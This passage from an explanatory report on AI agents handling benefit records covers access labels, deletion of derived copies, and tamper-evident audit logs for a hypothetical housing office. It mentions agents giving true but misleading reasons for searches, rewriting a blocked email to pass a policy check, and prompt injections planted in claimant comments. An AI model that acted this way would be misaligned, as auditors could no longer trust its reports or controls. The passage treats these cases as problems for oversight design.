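A simple label lists who may receive the data. If an output draws on two inputs, only people allowed to receive both may receive it:

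*readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2)*

Suppose investigators and payment clerks may see benefit records, but only investigators may see wages. A note that combines the two would carry a label limiting it to investigators. If the agent tries to email the note to a clerk, the software checks the label and blocks the email. At the Treasury, a label limiting the payment file to the bureau could have stopped the email to the General Services Administration if the label had survived the export to Excel and the email system had checked it.

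Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. The software can mark a claimant's comment as text from an outsider and refuse any tool call whose contents depend on it. A prompt injection may still mislead the model, but it does less harm because the model cannot act on the planted instruction. Surapani and colleagues want each tool call to undergo a joint check of who passed authority to the agent and where the content behind the request came from.

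Labels are hard to calculate for a language model's output, because the output may depend on anything in the context. As with purpose labels, combining every restriction could eventually block all use of the output.

One remedy is to keep most of the data away from the main model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested a system called CaMeL that does this. A first model turns the user's instruction into a short program before seeing any retrieved text. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the text and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks each tool call against the rules. On a test of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without such protection. Performance might drop more in an investigation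 where each search depends on the results of the last, because the first model has to write the program in advance.

People also mislabel data. The inquiry into the 2023 network error found 12 reports that named Americans but lacked the correct mark for personal data. According to Wainstein, staff commonly believed that only sensitive details such as Social Security numbers counted as personal data. A label based on the field's source, such as "wage file", is more reliable than one that depends on the author's judgment, though it is less precise for a caseworker's free-text notes.

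### Revealing combinations

An agent can obey all these limits and still learn something the office wanted to keep from it. For example, the housing agent could work out that a claimant has fled to a shelter using only the fields its purpose statement permits. Even a shelter with a secret address can stand out as a building where nine adults with different surnames all arrived within the past year.

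The office cannot simply list the dangerous combinations, because *n* fields have *2ⁿ − n − 1* combinations of two or more, which is 57 for six fields and over a million for 20. Fields that look harmless separately can reveal a lot together. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation with newer census data in 2006 and got 63%.

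Surapani and colleagues call limits on what an agent may accumulate "aggregation bounds" and list them among the field's main unsolved problems. One partial solution is a rule that depends on what the agent has already read. In a 1989 model by David Brewer and Michael Nash for consultants who advise competing firms, a consultant who has opened one bank's files may no longer open its rival's. The software could similarly withhold a claimant's wage history from an agent that has read the dates of her moves. But the agent might save those dates in its notes for another run, so the software would have to track what each agent has learned over months.

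Giving the agent answers instead of records works better for routine questions. The software could compare the files and report only whether another adult with wages above a set amount lives at the address. The agent would never see the list of residents or the dates, so it could not notice that the well-paid man's address was a year out of date. An investigator would have to check this before accusing anyone.

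If the software refuses a lookup with the reply "protected address", it reveals to the agent and its user that someone there is in hiding. To avoid this, the office can remove protected households before the run and give the same "no record" reply for them as for an address that doesn't exist. Investigators then need to know that "no record" is not evidence that a claimant lives alone.

### Blocked work and workarounds

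Strict limits will sometimes block work that the office wants done. For example, an agent restricted to people who share a claimant's address will miss an undeclared partner whose license lists his mother's address in another county. Such failures can matter far more than a missed overpayment, as in the case of the agencies that the 9/11 Commission criticized for keeping their records apart.

The agent therefore needs a way to request more data. It could pause, specify the person and field it needs, give the reason, and let a supervisor approve that addition for that run only. This works if requests are rare. A supervisor who receives 80 a day will start approving them without reading them, and the office's records will wrongly suggest that each one was carefully reviewed. Repeated requests for the same field suggest that the purpose statement is too narrow or that staff are using the agent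 for something else. In either case, the office should reconsider the statement instead of approving the requests one by one.

People also work around limits that slow them down. An investigator whose agent cannot open court records may ask a colleague to read them out, which recreates the Treasury's over-the-shoulder access. Administrators may respond to complaints by giving every agent broad permissions in advance. The office should remove any permissions an agent has not used in the past month and keep a quick way to restore those that turn out to be needed.

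The limits themselves need testing, because people whose access is too wide usually have no reason to report it. The network's "everyone" setting lasted eight weeks, until a team studying something else came across it. Each night, the housing office could run a test agent that tries to open a fictional protected file, read an employer's name and use an expired credential. If any attempt succeeds, the software should suspend the real agents until someone finds out why.

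## Controlling copies, memory and deletion

Access limits control what an agent can open, but they don't affect copies that already exist. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5 and the EU police agency Europol all received personal data in their ordinary work, then kept some of it longer than their rules allowed.

### Reports that DHS rejected and kept

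DHS kept fusion centers' draft reports even after its reviewers cancelled them, including the one on a Muslim group's reading list. Its rules gave intelligence staff up to 180 days to decide whether they could keep information about an American, but the cancelled drafts had no deletion date. The Senate subcommittee concluded in 2012 that storing them indefinitely violated the department's policies and the Privacy Act, according to the ACLU's *Intelligence Effort Named Citizens, Not Terrorists*.

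The Privacy Act generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise First Amendment rights such as speech and religion. One exception covers records within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity. The department would struggle to claim that exception for a report on a talk at a mosque after its own reviewers had rejected the report on civil liberties grounds.

DHS's general defense was that it had already fixed many faults, which does not explain why it still held cancelled drafts. It had a plausible reason to keep some trace of them, since they showed what its reviewers had stopped. Senate investigators could read the drafts only because DHS still had them.

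### MI5's "ungoverned spaces"

MI5 had a deletion policy but did not apply it throughout a computer system that held data gathered under warrants. British law requires the agency to destroy every copy of intercepted material, including extracts and summaries, once it has no authorised reason to keep it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled on the failure in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), brought by two campaign groups.

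The tribunal found serious failings from late 2014, when an internal minute recorded that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. Later papers described parts of the system as "ungoverned spaces" and a "wild west". Internal reviews found that MI5 had not applied its deletion policy to the stored data and did not understand what the system held.

MI5 did not tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees it, until February 2019. It later accepted that it should have done so in 2016. It said that "we did not sufficiently understand the issues ourselves" until board discussions in late 2018. The commissioner rejected this, concluding that the board had a clear view of the problem by January 2018. The tribunal found no evidence that officers had tried to hide anything, but called the delay "a serious misjudgement".

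How officials classified the problem contributed to the delay. MI5 and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for it, recorded a "compliance risk" and rated it red, then amber. Home Office officials took this to mean MI5 might break the law in future, when it was already doing so. In October 2018, MI5 told them it no longer needed to brief the commissioner because the rating had improved to amber. That month, MI5's board learned that the system was not handling data lawfully.

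The public record doesn't show how much of this was bulk data, most of which is about people nobody suspected. The tribunal found "a substantial failure" in MI5's use of bulk communications data, such as records of who contacted whom, but gave its reasons in a secret judgment. MI5 said the problems with its other bulk datasets were minor.

The tribunal ruled that ministers had issued warrants unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019, but it refused to order MI5 to destroy the data. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion of it too long, and that destroying it would harm national security. It also thought it impractical to work out which warrants were unlawful and what data had come from each. An organisation that cannot trace its data may therefore be unable to delete it even after losing in court.

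### Europol's unsorted files

Police forces in EU countries send Europol large datasets to analyse. Under the rules in force in early 2022, Europol could process data only about people with an established link to crime, such as suspects and witnesses, but it had to examine the files to identify them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies' use of personal data, found that this often took years. In January 2022, after an inquiry and a formal warning, the supervisor ordered Europol to sort each new dataset within six months or erase it, and gave it 12 months to deal with the data it already held (EDPS, 2022).

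Europol had moved the unsorted data into a separate, secure environment. In its published answers to questions about the order (2022), the supervisor accepted that this reduced the risk of wrongly linking someone to a crime, but not that it made the storage lawful. According to the IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022), Europol objected that the order would affect its "ability to analyse complex and large datasets", and the EU's home affairs commissioner called the potential risk "huge". The supervisor considered six months long enough to extract whatever investigators needed.

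EU legislators changed the law before the 12 months were up. From June 28, 2022, member states could retroactively authorise Europol to process datasets they had already sent (Wahl, *General Court*, 2023). The supervisor sued, arguing that the change legalised past storage and threatened the office's independence. The EU's General Court dismissed the case because the new provisions did not directly affect the supervisor's legal situation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor*, 2023).

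An adviser to the higher Court of Justice sided with the supervisor in 2025, but the court rejected the appeal on November 17, 2026. In the critical commentary *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, Alexandersson (2026) points out that the judges did not decide whether the amendment or Europol's continued processing was lawful. The European Commission has proposed letting Europol process more data before anyone establishes a link to crime. It argues that cross-border investigations need faster sharing and more advanced analysis, as Alexandersson (2026) reports in *EU vill ge Europol ännu mer makt över våra personuppgifter*.

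The county's housing office could undermine its own deletion rules in the same way, by extending a 90-day limit on day 89. It will sometimes have good reason to, but a longer limit should normally apply only to data the office collects afterward, and someone outside the team that runs the agent should approve any exception.

### Where an agent leaves personal data

An agent's software routinely makes copies during every run, whereas people usually copy a file on purpose. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), which cover systems built on large language models, list unintended retention of personal data among the risks. They also warn that people may be unable to exercise their rights if nobody can see where their data went.

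Suppose the housing office has to delete a claimant's record after the agent has used it. Parts of the record could remain in eight places:

| Place | What may remain | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text of her record | Ending the run and deleting any saved copy of its state |
| Saved memory | A note such as "partner works nights" | Finding and deleting the note |
| Semantic index | Passages from her file and the numbers calculated from them | Removing both and rebuilding the index |
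| Caches | Recent search results and the model provider's stored calculations | Clearing them or confirming that they have expired |
| Summaries | A sentence about her in a report on her district | Writing the summary again without her record |
| Drafts | Unsent letters and earlier versions of the list of households | Deleting every version |
| Other agents' inputs | Her address, sent to a second agent for a wage check | Sending the deletion request to that agent's software too |
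| Agent log | The full text of each search result | Replacing the text with a reference |

Deletion must also reach exported files and backups. Removing one person from an old backup is often impractical, so the office can keep a list of deleted record numbers and delete those records again whenever it restores a backup. If anyone trains a model on the agent's runs, the model may memorise parts of a record, and no method yet removes them reliably. The office should therefore forbid such training in its contract with the provider.

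Moving old notes to an archive that the agent cannot search is not deletion, just as keeping data in a separate environment was not deletion at Europol. Britain's code of practice on interception sets a clearer standard by defining destruction as deleting data so that access becomes impossible.

The British definition of a copy would work less well for an agent, because it covers an extract or summary only if the text shows that it came from an interception. The note "partner works nights" doesn't show its source, so it would not count as a copy. The office's definition should cover everything derived from a record, labeled or not.

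### Tracing a record to its copies

To find unlabeled copies, the software has to record where each one came from when the agent creates it. Every source record needs a permanent number. Whenever the agent writes a note, summary or message, the software saves it with the numbers of its "parents", meaning all the items in the agent's context at that time.

To delete record 417, the software finds every item that has 417 as a parent, then every item that has one of those as a parent, and so on until it finds nothing new. For example, record 417 may lead to a household summary, the summary to a message to a second agent, and the message to that agent's note about a wage check. The note must be deleted even if the second agent never opened record 417.

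As with access labels, the links build up over a long run. If the context holds records on 300 households, deleting one claimant's record would mean deleting notes about all the others. The model's account of which records it used is not reliable enough to narrow down which notes to delete.

The office can reduce the problem by starting the agent with an empty context for each household, so that each summary is derived from perhaps five records. The agent would then be less likely to detect that the same man appears at two addresses, but ordinary software could check for that separately.

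### Why summaries and indexes are harder than tables

A table stores each claimant in a separate row with an identifying number, so the office can delete one row without changing the others. Deleting a claimant from a summary is harder because it mixes facts from many records. If the agent has written that "most households on Elm Street have an undeclared adult", the office can't remove one household's data from that sentence. Deleting a claimant's name may also leave in place a conclusion that depended on her wages. It is safer to discard the summary and have the agent write a new one from the remaining records.

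Some passages in a semantic index describe a claimant without naming her, so a search for her name will miss them. The software therefore has to store the source record's number with each passage.

Many indexes also link each entry to others with similar meanings and follow those links during a search. Removing an entry can break a route to its neighbors, so the software often just marks the entry as deleted and hides it from results. The data stays in place until someone rebuilds the index.

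A model can reconstruct text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by John Morris and colleagues, describes a model that exactly recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. It also recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. An office that deletes the original passages but keeps their embeddings may therefore still hold personal data.

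### The marked-record test

An auditor can test deletion with a fictional claimant, much like the one used to check the logging:

1. Give the claimant a unique name and a distinctive fact that would survive paraphrasing, such as a complaint about three parrots in her flat.
2. Add her to the source records and give the agent ordinary tasks that lead it to read her file, save a note, write a summary and pass her details to another agent.
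3. Confirm that her data reached each place in the table. If it never reached the saved memory, finding nothing there later proves nothing.
4. Delete her record at the source, using the office's normal procedure and without telling the agent's operators which record is the test.
5. Wait until the stated deletion period ends, say 30 days.
6. Search every store for her name, record number and parrots. Inspect the index's underlying files as well as its search results, restore a recent backup, and ask the agent about her in a new run.

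The agent's answers are the weakest part of the test, because a model can omit something that is still in its memory. But a correct answer about the parrots shows that a copy remains.

A deletion test on only one record may miss an occasional fault. If a proportion *p* of deletions leave a copy behind, and the faults occur independently, the chance that *n* test records will reveal at least one is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. For a fault that affects one deletion in ten, the chance is 88% with 20 records and about 95% with 29. The auditor should vary the records, since a fault may affect only scanned letters or only messages between agents.

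Test records can trigger real payments or visits from investigators, so someone outside the team must hold a list of them to prevent this. The test also covers only the places the auditor thinks to search. It would miss a spreadsheet on an employee's laptop, like the one at the Treasury, so the auditor should also trace what the agent's users exported.

### Deleting data without destroying evidence

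The agent log creates the most difficult conflict between auditing and deletion. An auditor may need the exact text the model received, for instance to find a planted instruction. But a log that keeps it all soon becomes another store of joined data, holding addresses and wages that the office has deleted everywhere else. If the office deletes the log instead, it may erase the only proof that an investigator used the agent to find a former partner.

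The usual compromise is to keep references and hashes in place of the content. A reference identifies the version of the record, the fields the agent received, the time and the run. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and any change to the text almost certainly produces a different code. If the wage agency still has that version of the record, an auditor can ask for a copy, calculate its hash and compare it with the stored hash to check that the agent saw the same text. A tamper-evident log should protect the hashes rather than the text, so that the office can delete the text without seeming to have altered the log.

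An auditor cannot recover text from its hash. If the wage agency has overwritten its record, or the office has deleted a claimant's comment, the auditor can no longer see the text the model was given. The office should therefore keep the full text for a short fixed period, long enough for a routine audit, and ask the agencies that supply its records to keep old versions for at least as long.

Simple hashes can also reveal the data they are meant to hide. There are at most a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a computer can hash them all in minutes and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. An auditor outside the agent's team should hold the key and destroy it when the hashes are no longer needed.

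The references remain personal data for an office that can still connect record 417 to a claimant. It is less clear whether they are personal data for an outside auditor who receives only the numbers. Finlay's *Signposts from Luxembourg* discusses a September 2025 case in which the EU Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. The office should still delete the references eventually, because a list showing that an agent checked someone 40 times for fraud can harm that person even without the files.

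When a claimant complains or an investigation begins, the office should suspend deletion for the runs concerned and move their full text to a store that only the investigators can open. Each suspension needs a stated reason and a review date. The claimant should also be able to request a suspension, since she may need the text to prove that someone misused her records.

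## What the log must record and how to keep it trustworthy

Misuse of records is often discovered months after the search, when the best evidence of why someone ran it may be what they wrote down at the time. The FBI took five years to get written reasons that auditors could use.

### From a menu to a written reason

In 2018, the surveillance court found that the FBI did not adequately document why its staff searched Section 702 data for information about Americans. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required a written explanation for each such search. Without these explanations from the FBI, the Justice Department's lawyers had little to check.

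The FBI added a reason field in 2019, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. When a user marked a search term as American, the software hid any intercepted content until the user gave a justification. Users could type one or pick one from a menu of common situations, such as the person being the subject of an investigation. In September 2021, the court called it "questionable how effectively" this menu produced the written statement of facts that the rules required. "Subject of an investigation" fits thousands of searches and does not explain why intercepted messages would help in a particular case. That fall, the FBI began making users type the specific facts.

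Users still entered the reason after running the search, just before they opened the results. Reviewers found several cases of staff using work-arounds to read the results without entering a reason. In September 2023, the FBI ended those work-arounds by requiring the reason before the search, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2024. But the field for the reason appears only if the user labels the search correctly. Before the 2023 change, one employee labeled a search for an American as a foreign one to avoid writing a reason.

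The share of reviewed FBI searches of Section 702 data that failed the legal standard dropped from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after April 2024. The inspector general thinks requiring a written reason probably helped by making staff consider the standard before each search. But the FBI also stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default in 2021 and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches, so nobody can isolate the effect of the written reason.

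Users with a sound reason to search sometimes ran the wrong search. In the year after April 2024, 37 searches for Americans failed the standard only because the user had mistyped the search term. In 12 others, a lawyer had approved the search with a limit, such as to one type of case, and the user left the limit out. Auditors caught these errors because they could compare the approved search with the one that ran.

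### When a model writes the reason

Typing a reason for a search takes a person some effort, which gives them a moment to reconsider. A model can produce a fluent reason for any search in seconds. When police officers entered "investigation" as their reason for searching license plates, auditors could see that the reason was empty. A model's reason will rarely look empty, but it may leave out what influenced the search, as the experiments with planted hints found.

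The housing office should therefore build each reason from parts that software can check. The case or task number has to match an open one. The investigator's instruction is included word for word, so an auditor can see what a human asked for. The agent must then justify searching this particular person by citing a record it has already received. For example, the agent might request a man's wages because license record 88121 shows the same address as claimant 417. The software checks that the two addresses match before allowing the request.

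A stated ground can be true without being the agent's real reason for singling someone out. If everyone on an agent's list shares an address with a claimant, the agent could accurately cite that address each time while choosing people for their foreign surnames. Checking the ground still stops the agent from inventing a connection, and it gives the auditor a specific fact to dispute.

The software should record the request and its reason before sending anything to the database, and add the result afterward. If it cannot write the first entry, it should block the search. A broken log will then stop the agent's work, but letting the agent continue would mean that nobody could audit its searches during that time.

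### One access, field by field

Suppose an investigator has asked the shared-home agent to check the 300 claimants in one district. On March 3, 2027, the agent looks up the wages of one of the 52 other adults at the claimants' addresses. The table combines the log entries for that lookup.

| Field | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Which task the access belongs to | Run 2,308; request in entry 8,101 at 10:14:07, result in entry 8,102 |
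| Agent and model version | What software made the request | Shared-home agent 1.4; model version of November 18, 2026; standing instructions, version 12 |
| Person responsible | Who answers for the run | Investigator 14, housing office |
| Authority | What that person passed on to the agent | Wage totals for 52 listed adults, until the run ends |
| Purpose | Why the access took place | Shared-home statement, version 2; task 611; instruction in entry 8,001; ground: license 88121 shows claimant 417's address |
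| Exact request | What the agent asked for | Wage totals for the holder of license 88121, July to December 2026 |
| Records returned | What it received | Two rows from the wage file, with version numbers and a keyed hash of each |
| Rule applied | Why the software allowed it | Rule 7, version 2: wages only for listed adults; allowed |
| Approval | Who agreed to it, if anyone had to | Not required under rule 7 |
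| Onward use | Where the information went | Entry 8,140: household summary; entry 8,377: shown to Investigator 14 |

The software cannot fill in the last field at the time of the search, and nobody should edit an old entry. So each onward use gets its own entry, which points back to the original access.

The log must record the model version because suppliers change their models. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to establish which model, instructions and settings were in use on the day of the recommendation. That information is often scattered across engineers' tools and emails.

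A missing or empty field can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three results of testing a log against a rule: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. If the office requires a supervisor's approval to open a protected address, but the log has no field for protected status, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent obeyed. The approval field should read "not required" when no approval is needed, because a blank could also mean that someone forgot to ask for it.

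The log should include requests that the software or a supervisor refused. The FBI keeps no count of the sensitive searches that its deputy director declined to approve, so it could not give the inspector general any examples. Nian and colleagues imagine a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

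The log should record more about an approval than the approver's name. FBI software asks users to enter the approving official and the date, and two sensitive searches relied on expired approvals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends a digital signature that ties the approver to the specific action. Shah and Kathrotia would also count how often the agent uses each approval, since an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times.

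Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the choice of log fields matters. They ran 240 multi-step tasks and planted a fault, such as a lost restriction or a reused approval, in half of them. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while their full record revealed 98.3%. When they removed the fields that link each output to its inputs, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The researchers chose both the faults and the fields, so a real office should expect a lower success rate.

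The table has no field for the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out deliberately because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some suppliers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. The housing office could still keep the reasoning separately for a short time to give auditors leads, as long as no rule depends on it.

### Hash chaining

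People who misuse records have an obvious motive to alter the log, and the intruders who broke into the Homeland Security network in 2026 deleted logs there. A tamper-evident log does not prevent this, but it lets an auditor detect the change. The usual method, hash chaining, makes each entry's hash depend on all the entries before it:

1. The software writes entry 1 in a fixed format, with the fields always in the same order, and calculates its hash, *h₁ = H(e₁)*.
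2. It adds *h₁* to entry 2 and hashes the two together, so *h₂ = H(e₂, h₁)*.
3. It continues in the same way, so that for every later entry *hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)*.
4. At set times, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the office.
5. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash and compares the results with those that outsiders hold.

The fixed format matters because the same information in a different order would produce a different hash, so a log that no one had tampered with would fail the check.

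Suppose Investigator 14 uses the agent to find a former partner, then persuades a technician to put another person's number in entry 8,101. This changes that entry's hash, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 8,102. The technician can hide the mismatch by recalculating every later hash, but can't change the copy that the state auditor received at midnight.

| What someone does to the log | What reveals it |
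|---|---|
| Changes, removes or swaps earlier entries | The hashes no longer match |
| Deletes the most recent entries | A later hash that an outsider holds |
| Rewrites the log and recalculates every hash | An original hash that an outsider holds |
| Shows two auditors different versions | The auditors compare their hashes |
| Writes a false new entry | Nothing in the chain |
| Never records an access | Nothing in the chain |

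Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on simulated agent activity. It detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split version, with no false alarms. That result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that their program works. They acknowledge that once intruders control the computer, the chain cannot guarantee that new entries are true. Intruders can also rewrite anything recorded since the office last sent a hash off-site, so sending one every hour exposes less of the log than sending one every night.

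An outside auditor may need to check one entry without receiving the others. A Merkle tree makes this possible by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole batch. Ten hashes are then enough to prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 1,024. Web browsers rely on this method to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar records for agents, cites a design in which a proof for a log of 80 million events takes three kilobytes.

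Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their batch hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. They consider this worthwhile mainly for disputes between two organisations that never agreed on who would hold the evidence. The housing office can instead send its hashes to the wage agency and the state auditor.

### Reconciling two logs

Even a perfect hash chain on the FBI's search log would not have given it a record of anyone using the participants filter. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise that every event reaches their recorder. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record from a system that the agent's team does not control.

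In reconciliation, the auditor compares the agent log with the database log, access by access. The software gives each request a number, which the database copies into its own log along with the agent's credential. The auditor can then match entries by number. Matching them by time is unreliable when the two systems' clocks differ or many requests arrive at once.

In run 2,308, the agent log lists 52 wage lookups and the wage agency's log lists 54 reads. The totals look close, but matching them one by one gives a different picture:

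| Result | Number | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs agree | 49 | Normal access |
| Both list the request, but the details differ | 1 | The database returned eight quarters of wages and the agent log shows two |
| Only the agent log lists it | 2 | A stored copy of an earlier result answered the request |
| Only the data-store log lists it | 4 | An automatic retry, a logging fault, or someone else using the agent's credential |

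The four extra reads matter most because information left the wage file and the agent's record does not show it. They may be harmless retries after a dropped connection, but in that case each should carry the original request's number and a note that it is a second attempt. Without that note, the auditor cannot distinguish a retry from the use of a stolen credential.

The two lookups that appear only in the agent log also need an explanation. If the agent read a stored copy, the store holding that copy should have its own log, as should the semantic index and the agent's saved notes. Otherwise an agent could work from copies for months while the wage agency's log showed no activity. An entry with no matching read could also be false, perhaps because someone added it to make an improper search look like part of a larger task.

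The auditor should request every read of the wage file during the period, including reads made under other credentials. If the agent can also use a permanent account, its reads through that account will not appear under run 2,308. The comparison is worth little if the same administrator can change both logs, so the wage agency should keep its log on its own system and give the auditor a copy directly.

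Shah and Kathrotia list access through unlogged routes as an unsolved problem. Reconciling the two logs narrows the problem to routes that neither log covers, such as an investigator reading wage figures aloud from a screen. The agent's software should also mark the start and end of each run and record how many entries the run produced. Without these markers, Nian and colleagues point out, a log may not show whether a step never happened or went unrecorded.

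### What logging costs

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent software is far from ready for this kind of audit. Their main figure comes from an automated scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted the model's output without checking it. The researchers state that these are security problems, not measurements of logging. It is still reasonable to connect them to audit readiness, because an agent that can run unchecked commands may reach data by a route that its logging software does not cover.

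Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice these delays, because a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. False alarms would bother them more, since Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which would mean about 12 interruptions in 1,000 such calls.

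Nian and colleagues also describe a method meant to work without logs. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. The method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in the main tests. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21% and 25%, though other methods reached 4% at most. The signal cannot show which records an agent read, so it would not help a claimant find out whether an agent looked up her address.

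The log takes little storage if it holds references instead of full text. Shah and Kathrotia offer an estimate "as an illustration only", using the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. A run with 1,000 events would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, or about 94 terabytes over six months. In their own test, Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per event.

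The housing agent's log would be tiny by comparison. Its entries would be longer because they include the reason and the rule, but even at two kilobytes for each of 16,200 accesses, the log would take only about 32 megabytes. Storing full text takes much more space, and storing screenshots takes even more. An agent that works by viewing screens can produce hundreds of megabytes of screenshots or more in 1,000 steps, and an auditor cannot retrieve an old screen from the database later.

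### Who may read the log

A log without names or wages can still reveal who is under suspicion. Investigators should not be able to browse it, because they could check whether a neighbor is under review without searching the benefit file. The agent should not be able to read it either, because old entries would give it another way to carry personal data from one run to the next.

Technicians need to see error messages, times and request numbers, but they rarely need to know whom a request was about. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers in the log with keyed hashes and keeping the full text in a separate, restricted store. An auditor looking into a complaint needs full details, but only for a few accesses.

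Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with a separate key. Their software derives a key for each batch from a master key, and then a key for each event from the batch key. Nobody can work backward from an event's key to the batch key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive three keys and read only those events.

The method depends on the operator's cooperation, because the operator chooses which keys to hand over. A court could also order the operator to disclose a batch key, which would expose every event in the batch. The housing office could reduce both problems by giving the master key to its independent auditor, who would give the agent's software one batch key a day. The agent's team could not then withhold evidence, and an intruder who stole that day's key could not read earlier entries.

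Reading the log also exposes personal information, so each reading needs an entry in a second log, which another team should keep. People in the records also have a claim to some of what the log contains. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about a Finnish bank that customers can ask when and why staff consulted their data, though they usually cannot learn which employees did so.

### Logging duties in Europe

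The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that the same minimum applies to organisations using the systems. Other laws, including data protection laws, can change the period.

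These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers. Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who may receive or keep essential benefits, so it would probably cover a European version of the housing agent.

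Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most of the log's contents open, listing specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For those systems, it requires logging the input data only for searches that led to a match, although a search without a match can also reveal something about a person. Official standards are supposed to fill in the details, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

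The 2016 directive on police data already requires European police to keep more precise logs. Their automated systems must record each time someone consults or discloses personal data. The log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted the data and who received it. These requirements are closer to the housing office's table than anything in Article 12, although the directive's drafters had human users in mind.

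### US rules and standards for agents

In the United States, the closest requirements come from older laws and security standards. The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to record the date, nature, purpose and recipient of most disclosures outside the agency, and to keep that record for at least five years. It exempts disclosures to an agency's own staff who need the information for their work, so an AI agent's searches within one agency could leave no such record.

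The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the security controls that federal agencies follow. Its control on audit records requires them to show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. It does not require them to state the purpose, so an agency could comply and still be unable to tell whether data was used to check for fraud or to do someone a favor. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also calls for records that support oversight and investigation, as Ojewale and colleagues note.

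In August 2025, NIST also proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including single agents and teams of agents. In February 2026, it announced an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity center asked for comments on a project about agent identity and authorization, with logging among the topics.

Technical bodies are also working on a common format. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a draft format for hash-chained agent logs at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The draft has no way to disclose selected entries, and nobody had published a test of it. Many developers already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does. Shah and Kathrotia found that its format for AI systems records times and tool calls but not how far to trust each source or how often an agent has used an approval. The housing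 office cannot recover information that the software never recorded, so it should write its own list of fields into the contract with the agent's supplier before the first run.

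## Reviewing the logs and acting on what they show

In October 2025, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported on the first year in which the department had to review every Section 702 search that the FBI labeled as a search for an American. The FBI combines these reviews with approval before each search and penalties afterward. An office that runs an AI agent has to decide which of these three measures it can copy.

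### Approval, review and penalties

Before searching for an American, an FBI employee must fill in a form and get a bureau lawyer's approval. The law also allows supervisors to approve these searches, but the FBI had left approval to lawyers when the report came out. A search for an elected official, a candidate, a political organisation or a journalist needs the deputy director's approval. Paul Abbate, who held that post until January 2025, said he refused several requests because of "optics" or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Staff can skip approval if a search could help prevent death or serious injury.

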